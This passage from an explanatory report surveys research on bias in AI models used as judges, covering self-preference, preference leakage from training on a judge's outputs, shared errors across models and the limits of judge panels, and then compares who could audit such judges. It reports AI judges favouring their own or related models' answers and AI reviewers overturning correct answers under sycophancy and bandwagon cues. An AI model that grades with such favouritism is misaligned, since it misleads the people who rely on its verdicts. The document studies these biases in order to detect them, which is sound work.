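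GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy at the same task above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled with their own name when the researchers swapped the labels.

The correlation is suggestive, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The judges were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

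More recent work suggests that hiding model names does little to prevent this bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own exact model higher than other judges ranked the same answers. Revealing the names slightly reduced the difference. The study ran each condition only once. It also had no verdicts from physicians, so some judges may have been right about their own answers.

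The evidence that judges favour related models is weaker than the evidence that they favour themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own outputs, GPT-4o only slightly. Among models built on Qwen, the judge favoured its relative in nine of 12 pairings. If positive and negative results were equally likely and independent, nine or more positives would occur about 7% of the time.

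### Training on the judge's outputs

Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a closely related one later acts as the judge, it may favour the model trained on those answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and used each set of answers to train a separate copy of Mistral 7B. The three resulting student models differed only in their teacher. The teachers then judged the students' answers in pairs on two public tests with a total of 1,305 questions.

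For students A and B, with teachers A and B as judges, the preference leakage score is

½ [ (*W*ᴀᴀ − *M*ᴀ) / *M*ᴀ + (*W*ʙʙ − *M*ʙ) / *M*ʙ ].

*W*ᴀᴀ is student A's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and *M*ᴀ is its average win rate across both judges. The terms for B are defined the same way. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the students were equally good and the judges equally biased, each student would have won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did.

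The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

An auditor who checks only whether the judge and the evaluated model come from the same company would miss the largest of these effects, because Mistral 7B comes from neither OpenAI nor Google.

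The students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had a score of only −0.1%, and repeating the experiment with Qwen2.5 14B as the student gave 1.7%. The score only measures a difference between two judges, so these low results may mean either that there was no leakage between them or that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had similar preferences and each favoured both students.

A judge doesn't seem to need to recognise its students' answers to favour them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify these answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart did so with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. In a later run, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style is a large part of the cause.

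The training method also matters. The score fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

It is less clear how much leakage distorts real leaderboards. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, three Vicuna models related to GPT-4 ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than on LMArena, which uses human votes. Three models are too few to settle the question. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so an outside auditor usually can't find out which models were trained on the judge's output.

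### Sharing mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

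Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

The researchers then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions the judges themselves had got wrong. As on MT-Bench, a reliable answer key would make these errors much less likely.

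Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative, and found that both made errors in the same places. Some of these apparent errors may come from the human labels, so if every judge disagrees with a label in the same way, an auditor should recheck the label before counting the disagreement as an error.

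### Separating bias from merit

A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where correct answers are easy to verify, using pairs with one right and one wrong answer. On mathematics, when the largest Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models chose their own answer, it was correct more than 95% of the time.

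But when Qwen2.5 72B had given the wrong answer and the other model the right one, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Both results can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Most of its self-preference was justified, but its verdicts were unreliable on the questions it had answered wrongly, where a judge was most needed.

Even that 86% doesn't prove favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checking whether the judge still chose it.

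An auditor can extend this method to all of a judge's answers. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 200 questions. Experts who don't know which model wrote each answer prefer the judge's answer on 120 questions and the rival's on 80. For each question, the auditor finds a control answer from an unrelated model. This answer is better than the rival's where the judge's answer was better, and worse where the judge's answer was worse. The judge then compares the control answers with the rival's.

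| Experts' verdict on the own and control answers | Questions | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the control answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the rival's | 120 | 108 (90%) | 102 (85%) |
| Worse than the rival's | 80 | 28 (35%) | 20 (25%) |
| All | 200 | 136 (68%) | 122 (61%) |

The 68% overstates the judge's self-preference. Merit accounts for 60 points of it, since the experts preferred the judge's answer on 120 of the 200 questions. Not all 28 wrong choices are due to favouritism either, because the judge makes 20 such errors when another model wrote the answer. The effect of authorship is the difference between the last two columns, which is 14 questions, or seven percentage points.

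With 200 questions, the margin of error on that difference is about nine points if we treat the two columns as independent. Reducing it to five points would take about 700 questions, though fewer may be enough because both columns use the same questions.

To test for family favouritism, the auditor repeats the comparison, replacing the judge's own answers with answers from other models in its family. The control answers have to come from models outside the family. Otherwise, a judge that favours its whole family would favour both sets of answers, and the bias would cancel out.

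Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when another model had written the inferior answer, and about half the results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries from the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This result seriously challenges the original finding, although it depends on another automated judge, GPT-5, for the quality labels.

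The 89.6% mostly shows that the older measure was poor. The remaining bias was large for some strong models. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers to factual questions 23 points more often than the control answers, though that figure comes from only 58 questions. Strong models make few mistakes, so an auditor needs a large test to find enough mistakes to study.

Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but with the control in place the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often became more biased.

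### Twenty models and answers of equal quality

Another way to hold merit constant is to compare only answers of about the same quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models and 100 general questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

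Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted a preference only if the model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they measured how often the model consistently chose a given answer when both came from other models. The bias score is the rate at which the model consistently chose its own answer, minus this baseline.

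| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 0.226 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Of the 20 models tested, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. More capable models weren't fairer. Thirteen models could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers, and of these, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were close to neutral. So an operator can't assume that the strongest available judge is impartial.

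A self-preference score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer after the two answers were swapped, so position decided nearly all of its verdicts and the test couldn't detect any self-preference.

The results also depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the 0.25 allowed between "equal" answers. Human experts agreed with the classification in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may undervalue its own answers, or GPT-5 and Gemini may overvalue them. The figures for Qwen3 235B Thinking are also hard to reconcile. Its overall bias is 0.124, but its bias is between 0.336 and 0.540 on each of the three task types that make up 86% of the questions.

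Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias in four models by asking each to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority of the five choices. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%. The study doesn't separate self-preference from a preference for the whole family.

### Auditing dependence between models

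The tests so far require the judge's verdicts. An auditor can also look for dependence in the models' own mistakes before using any of them as a judge. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, set out a method that needs only the models' answers to questions with known solutions. It works as follows:

1. Have all the models answer the same questions and record which ones each model gets wrong.
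2. For each pair of models, *i* and *j*, measure a question's difficulty, *d*, as the share of the other models that got it wrong.
3. Use logistic regression to estimate each model's probability of failure, *p*, at each level of difficulty. If the two models fail independently at a given difficulty, they both fail with probability *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ.
4. Calculate the Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI), the average over all questions of (1 − *d*)ʷ × (*F* − *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ). *F* is 1 if both models failed and 0 otherwise, and a larger *w* gives more weight to easy questions.
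5. On multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, check whether they chose the same wrong option. The other models' errors show how popular each wrong option is. If *c* is the probability of a match based on popularity alone, the question contributes (−log *c*) × (*S* − *c*), where *S* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The sum of these contributions, divided by the total number of questions, is the Cumulative Information Gain (CIG).
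6. Simulate independent models many times to see how often chance alone would produce scores this high, and adjust for the number of pairs tested.

Suppose two of the 16 other models fail an easy question, and each model in the pair has a 10% chance of failing it. If both fail, the question adds 0.875 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.87, to the total before averaging, with *w* set to 1. Now suppose 14 of the 16 fail a hard question, and each model in the pair has a 90% chance of failing it. If both fail, the question adds only 0.125 × (1 − 0.81), or about 0.02. CIG similarly gives little weight to a match on a wrong answer that most models tend to give.

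The researchers tested 18 models from six families. They estimated dependence from 1,000 biology and psychology questions, then had three of the models judge answers to 1,000 law and business questions. When a judge passed an answer, its verdict tended to be less reliable if it shared more errors with the model that wrote the answer. The rank correlation was 0.508 for BEI and 0.520 for CIG, where 1 would be a perfect match. On mathematics problems, the figures were 0.441 and 0.457.

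This evidence is weaker than it looks because its outcome measure, precision (the share of passed answers that are correct), depends on how good the evaluated model is. A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them, has a precision of 95% for a model that is right 80% of the time, but 82% for a model that is right half the time. An auditor should instead compare the share of each model's wrong answers that the judge passes.

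The correlation also depends on the choice of *w*. For BEI on mathematics, it was 0.032 with *w* at 0, 0.441 at 1 and 0.275 at 2, so an auditor should fix *w* before seeing the results. The method measures a question's difficulty by how many other models fail it, so it treats a mistake that every model makes as a sign of a hard question and gives it no weight. It can therefore show that two models are unusually alike, but it can't detect blind spots that all the models share.

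Kuai and colleagues also used the dependence scores to reduce the influence of dependent judges in a panel of three. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority vote to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so the dependence scores added almost nothing. The framework is more useful for deciding which pairs of models to investigate than for correcting their verdicts.

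### What a panel of judges can and can't do

Many operators use judges from several companies in the hope that their biases will cancel out. How much this helps depends on how often the judges make the same errors. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Five judges with a correlation of 0.20 are equivalent to about 2.8 independent judges (5 / 1.8). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences.

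| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were also the most accurate panel, so an operator shouldn't choose judges by their effective number alone. That number shows how much weight to give the judges' agreement. Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when every vote from ten open-model judges is treated as separate evidence. Up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when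 they counted each pair of answers only once.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine judges from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

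Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 48.2% when the number of votes went from one to five. Judges from different families still made correlated errors when they all used the same prompt. Adding judges also costs more. Shared errors are just as much of a problem when an auditor uses a second model to check the first.

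A panel is better at diluting one judge's preference for its own family. Suppose the Anthropic judge, one of three on GDPval-AA, raised the win rate of Anthropic's models by seven percentage points, as in the worked example. If it handled a third of the comparisons, the overall effect would be about 2.3 percentage points, or 16 Elo points. That is still more than Claude Opus 5.5's nine-point Elo lead on GDPval-AA. A judge could also be biased against its own family, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in the 20-model study. Barring judges from scoring their own family would remove the direct effect, but not leakage or shared errors.

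An auditor with the full record of verdicts can check for favouritism by calculating each model family's win rate separately for each judge. If Anthropic's models do better with the Anthropic judge than with the other two, on comparable tasks and against the same opponents, that points to favouritism. If all three judges overrate the same answers, the win rates will match across judges, and only labels from human experts will reveal the error.

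## Choosing who carries out the audit

The tests an audit can include depend partly on who carries it out, because an outsider with no stake in the scores may not get the operator's record of the judge's verdicts.

Seven kinds of auditor are realistic candidates. The choice among them depends on five things: independence (whether the auditor gains from a particular result), skill (whether it understands both AI judges and the subject of the test), access (what it can examine), accountability (what happens after a bad audit), and cost.

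| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Access | Accountability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's maker | Low | Knows the model, but not every subject | The model, but not the operator's verdicts | Commercial reputation | Low |
| The team that uses the judge | Mixed | Knows the subject, often weaker on statistics | Its own prompts and verdicts | Suffers from its own mistakes | Mostly staff time |
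| The benchmark operator | Low | Knows the test | Questions, verdicts and configuration | Readers can stop trusting the scores | Low |
| Academic researchers | Usually high | Strong on method | Mostly public data | Others can repeat the work | Low for the operator |
| Specialist nonprofits and firms | Depends on funding | Strong on AI testing | Whatever the contract allows | Contract and reputation | High |
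| Government institutes | High towards companies | Varies by country | Can be deep, but often voluntary | Public oversight | Taxpayers pay |
| Another AI model | May share the judge's errors | Uneven | Whatever its user supplies | Falls on its user | Very low |

### The company that makes the judge

Google's models often serve as judges, including one of the three on GDPval-AA, so Google is an interested party when it gives advice on auditing them. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes guidance that the company issued in October 2026. It has three parts:

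1. Measure stability by having the judge score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. Compare the verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
3. Use several judges. One method gives each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished formatting can't raise the score for everything else. Another runs at least two different models on the same output and compares their scores.

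A judge's maker is well placed to give this kind of help because it knows how it trained the model and when it changes the version, and it can fix faults that outsiders can only report. It can also spread good practice with little effort. Google Cloud offers customers tools for evaluating the judge in its evaluation service, and Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* tells teams to refine a judge's prompt until its verdicts match human labels, then test the judge on new inputs. The October guidance also warns, more frankly than one might expect from a vendor, that judges miss unsafe outputs and overrate models from their own family.

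But a method for auditing judges is different from an audit. A team can follow all three parts without learning how Gemini performs as a judge on anyone else's benchmark, and Google has a commercial reason not to publish an embarrassing result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example from aviation. By the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. A bad AI judge is rarely so dangerous, but staff who audit their employer's product face the same kind of pressure.

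The third part of the guidance also has a technical weakness. According to Lagonsin, Google suggests that consensus between models can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. Ding (2026) argues in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that agreement doesn't mean accuracy, and the shared errors in Hossain and colleagues' panels support this.

A maker's own tests are still worth reading, but anyone who relies on the judge should check the results that matter most.

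### The team that relies on the judge

A team that uses a judge to make decisions has a good reason to want to know how accurate it is. DataRobot, which sells AI software, describes its own experience in *Judging judges*. The company switched a document-search system to open models that it ran itself. The system's scores on hard tests such as FinanceBench seemed to show a breakthrough, until the team looked at how the judge was grading and found that it could accept confident but wrong answers. The team then built a set of human-labelled answers and used it to compare judge configurations.

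Such a team also knows what a good answer looks like in its own work. The machine-learning consultant Hamel Husain recommends on hamel.dev that one senior expert set the standard, such as a psychologist for a mental-health assistant or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. People in an organisation often disagree about quality, and using a single expert makes the labels consistent.

Using one labeller keeps the labels consistent, but an auditor then can't measure how far competent people disagree. hamel.dev also lists as an advantage that experts who help to shape a system feel invested in it and are more likely to approve of it. That may help to get a product adopted, but an auditor shouldn't have a reason to approve. A simple remedy is to keep the senior expert and have somebody outside the project label part of the sample without seeing the expert's labels.

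The results are also hard to apply elsewhere. A hospital that regrades 300 chatbot replies learns whether the judge works for its own patients and staff, but a hospital with different patients or another language would have to repeat much of the work. That hardly matters for a private decision, but when hundreds of buyers rely on a public score, it would be wasteful for each to run a separate audit, and most wouldn't bother.

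### The benchmark operator

The operator can audit more thoroughly than anyone else because it already has all the records. It can rerun a suspicious comparison the same afternoon and correct the leaderboard the next day. Artificial Analysis took a first step toward this kind of audit in August 2026, when it validated its new judge.

Operators can still overlook serious faults for a long time. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found previously undocumented problems in popular benchmarks that use judges. The study introduced two measures. Schematic adherence measures how far a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the separate criteria. Psychometric validity measures whether the criteria give consistent results and assess different things. Many widely used judges didn't follow their rubrics. The rankings looked orderly anyway, because a Bradley–Terry model turns almost any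 set of verdicts into a neat list.

A leaderboard operator's product is its ranking, and readers and sponsors like rankings to be stable. If the operator finds a fault in its judge, it has to explain why last month's scores were wrong. This can make even an honest operator search less thoroughly for faults.

European product rules offer a sensible compromise. Brundage and colleagues describe how a manufacturer may declare that its own product meets the safety rules if it tests against agreed standards, keeps detailed technical records and accepts legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an approved outside body must also review the design and run tests. A benchmark operator could do the same by publishing its own audit, with the labels and verdicts behind it, and having an outsider audit the most consequential scores. Without a legal penalty, however, the operator's declaration would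 give less assurance than a manufacturer's.

### Academic researchers and shared tests

Academics can audit a judge without asking anyone's permission, as Norman and colleagues and Soumik did. Publishing an audit also makes the auditors accountable in a way that a confidential audit does not. Norman and colleagues, for example, gave enough detail for a reader to find the mismatch in how they counted ties, which a client who received only a summary would probably have missed.

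Academic researchers mostly test judges on public data and with their own prompts. Their results can reveal a model's weaknesses, but they can't establish whether an operator's configuration works on its private questions. Academics also have an incentive to report problems, since a striking failure is easier to publish than a finding that a judge works well.

A shared test can deal with some of this. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, set one up for judges of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches documents and writes an answer with citations. It uses material from existing research competitions, mainly those at TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search technology. A round works as follows:

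1. The competition's organisers supply the questions, and the participating teams submit their systems' answers.
2. The judges score the answers before any human labels are available. The organisers can hide which team wrote which answer.
3. Human assessors label the answers, and the organisers keep these labels secret until the round ends.
4. An online service compares each judge with the human assessors in three ways: the ranking of the systems, the labels for individual answers, and the preferences between pairs of answers.

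With the steps in this order, no company can have trained its model on the labels, because they don't exist yet. Some leakage is still possible, for example if the questions come from search logs that a developer has already used for training. The organisers can also insert misleading passages into the source documents to test whether they fool a judge.

Comparing rankings as well as individual labels is particularly useful for an operator, because a judge may make many mistakes that affect all systems equally and leave the ranking intact, or only a few that all benefit one system. Auto-Judge also has measures that focus on the top of the ranking, where readers care most about the order.

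Auto-Judge is limited to one type of task, and its timetable depends on the competitions that supply its material. Farzi and colleagues say a large campaign such as TREC can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars. Many teams share the benefit, however, and participants can submit their judges as packaged software that the organisers can rerun on new questions. An operator could enter the same configuration it uses on its leaderboard. This would give a result the operator couldn't influence, though it wouldn't replace an audit on the operator's own data.

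### Specialist nonprofits and firms

A specialist can combine an outsider's independence with an insider's access, if the contract is good enough. Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed case for this in AI. They want outside auditors to use confidential information to examine the companies that build the most advanced models, and to publish conclusions that others can rely on. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The paper applies the levels to companies and their AI systems, but they adapt well to judges, as the last column of this table shows.

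| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine at an AI company | A comparable audit of a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Model access through an API and a little confidential information | Test the judge on newly labelled answers, but trust the operator's description of the configuration |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Also recalculate a sample of published scores from the raw verdicts |
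| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant records, with authority to pursue any concern | Review every change to the judge configuration when it happens |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Rule out invented verdicts or a secretly substituted judge |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable straight away. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. Judges should be easier to audit than large AI companies, because the auditor has to examine a benchmark operator's few prompts and log of verdicts rather than understand data centres, unreleased models and how staff make decisions.

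The levels are most useful for stopping people from reading too much into a clean report. An AAL-1 audit can find glaring faults, but it would miss an operator that described one configuration and ran another. People also read too much into financial audits. Much of the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a poor record of detecting deliberate deception.

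There are few specialists to hire. The best-known advocate of outside audits is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage co-founded after seven years at OpenAI. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that AVERI doesn't perform audits itself, so someone who wants a judge audited can use its ideas but will have to find another auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank that is trying to make third-party auditing "effective and universal". Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that it is also working on auditing standards.

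RAND and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also have relevant experience. RAND has tested judges for its own evaluations. CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a test in which a judge compared haiku written by different models. Changing only the template of the comparison prompt substantially reordered the resulting Elo ranking. Judging haiku is unusually subjective, but a specialist who has seen this happen will know to try a second template. Both organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organisations set up in December 2025 to agree on shared standards.

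Sceptics can reasonably point out that some people who recommend more audits would also sell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors who work at AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. The field is also tiny. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, and that a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI.

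The shortage matters less for auditing judges than for auditing AI companies. An audit of a medical judge mainly needs a competent statistician and some doctors, who needn't work for the same organisation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire subcontractors for missing skills and take responsibility for the whole report. They cite evidence from financial auditing that audits improve when lead auditors must sign their findings. Whoever commissions a judge audit could ask for a signature at no cost.

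### Government institutes

Unlike private auditors, governments don't depend on winning the next contract and can acquire legal powers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test some models before release, with more access than most outsiders get. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

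They nevertheless argue against relying mainly on governments, which struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with new models. They again cite the 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator couldn't match private salaries and lacked the expertise to understand the plane's new flight-control system, which it wrongly classified as low-risk.

Their own figures weaken this argument a little. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it larger than either nonprofit whose size they estimate, so at least one government has managed to recruit on a large scale. Other countries could share the work. In July 2025, Singapore, Japan, the UK and six other members of an international network of institutes announced a joint test of AI agents, and a similar exercise could compare judges across languages. The US centre has far fewer resources than the UK institute, so the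 argument may still hold in many places.

A government can also become too powerful as an auditor. A policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists criticises US Executive Order 14409, which deals with advanced AI models. The proposal objects to one body both setting the standards and verifying compliance, because no outside technical expert could catch that body's errors. It suggests that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors.

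The same danger would arise if a public institute designed a benchmark, chose the judge and then certified the scores, because it would still be a first-party auditor. Brundage and colleagues prefer that private auditors do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum requirements, accredit the auditors and punish negligence. That seems about right for judges, except that a public body that relies on a judge's scores should be able to check the judge without taking a contractor's word.

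### Another AI model

Unlike a human auditor, a model can review thousands of verdicts overnight for a few dollars. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. One model answers a question and writes out its reasoning. A second model, which they call the auditor, receives the question, reasoning and answer, and gives the final verdict. The auditor's prompt contains no warning about bias.

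The first model was always Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The cue was a claim that most people chose a certain option (bandwagon), an expert endorsement (authority), an irrelevant remark (distraction) or the user's own opinion (sycophancy). The table shows how often the final answer was correct. Each figure is based on about 200 questions.

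| Second model | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |

Wang, Lou and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that review by a model from another family consistently improves accuracy. Adding the second model lowered accuracy in 13 of the 20 combinations, although a few of those differences are too small to mean much.

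Kimi's results are especially strange. Answering the bandwagon questions alone, Kimi was right 87.5% of the time and Qwen 83%, but when Kimi reviewed Qwen's answers, only 40% of the final answers were right. Kimi must have changed about 43 of every 100 answers from right to wrong. A reviewer that approved everything would have done twice as well. The researchers argue that resisting a bias and overturning another model's biased reasoning are different abilities, which may be true but doesn't explain why Kimi rejected so many correct answers. A technical fault, such as output that the scoring software couldn't read, seems at least as likely, and someone should check the transcripts before drawing conclusions about Kimi.

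The researchers then used half of the questions to choose the best second model for each type of bias and tested the choices on the other half. Average accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o always reviewed the answers and 80.5% with no review. The whole advantage over GPT-4o came from sycophancy, for which the procedure chose GLM-5 instead. To use this procedure, an operator also has to know in advance which bias is present, and operators seldom do.

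Replacing Qwen with Kimi would have been simpler and worked about as well as the entire procedure, with one model call instead of two. Kimi alone averaged 88.6% accuracy across the same four biases. Wang, Lou and colleagues assume that the operator can't replace its judge, perhaps because of cost or a contract. An operator that can replace its judge should consider doing so first.

Chain-of-Models corrects individual verdicts as they arrive, so it is a second judge. An AI agent that looks for faults in a whole benchmark is closer to an auditor. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used such an agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each task's instructions, files and grading method, and had to cite evidence for every fault. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, including 42.2% of those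 in safety benchmarks and 41.5% of those in medical ones.

The researchers checked the agent against faults that people had found independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of agents that work in the command line, had proposed fixes for 21 problems. The agent found 14 of these problems, and 58% of its findings matched one of them. On two scientific benchmarks, it found 63% and 83% of the known faults, and 50% and 41% of its findings matched a known fault. Some of the unmatched findings were real faults that people had missed, but others must have been false alarms, so the true share of faulty tasks may be well below 25.7%.

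This is good enough to draw up a list of things to check. It doesn't show that an agent can audit a judge, because Wang, Bianchi and colleagues excluded benchmarks with subjective grading and those that test evaluation methods. To find out whether an agent can, somebody would have to repeat the experiment with judges that have known faults.

Models could also help decide which cases people should review. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes a panel of small models that check whether a chatbot's replies comply with European regulations. When the models disagree, a person decides. The models ran on a laptop, which keeps confidential data inside the organisation, but they weren't very good at the task. On 49 labelled cases, their agreement with the labels ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, and changing the order of the questions lowered one model's agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

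Having a person review the cases where the models disagree is a sensible use of limited time. But this alone misses errors that all the models share, so an auditor should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. A named person should be responsible for the conclusions, since a model can't lose its licence or be held to account by a client.

### Who pays

Most outside assessors of AI rely on a mix of donations and payments from AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this arrangement unsustainable, because many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate. Equity stakes and bonuses linked to a company's performance can also compromise them.

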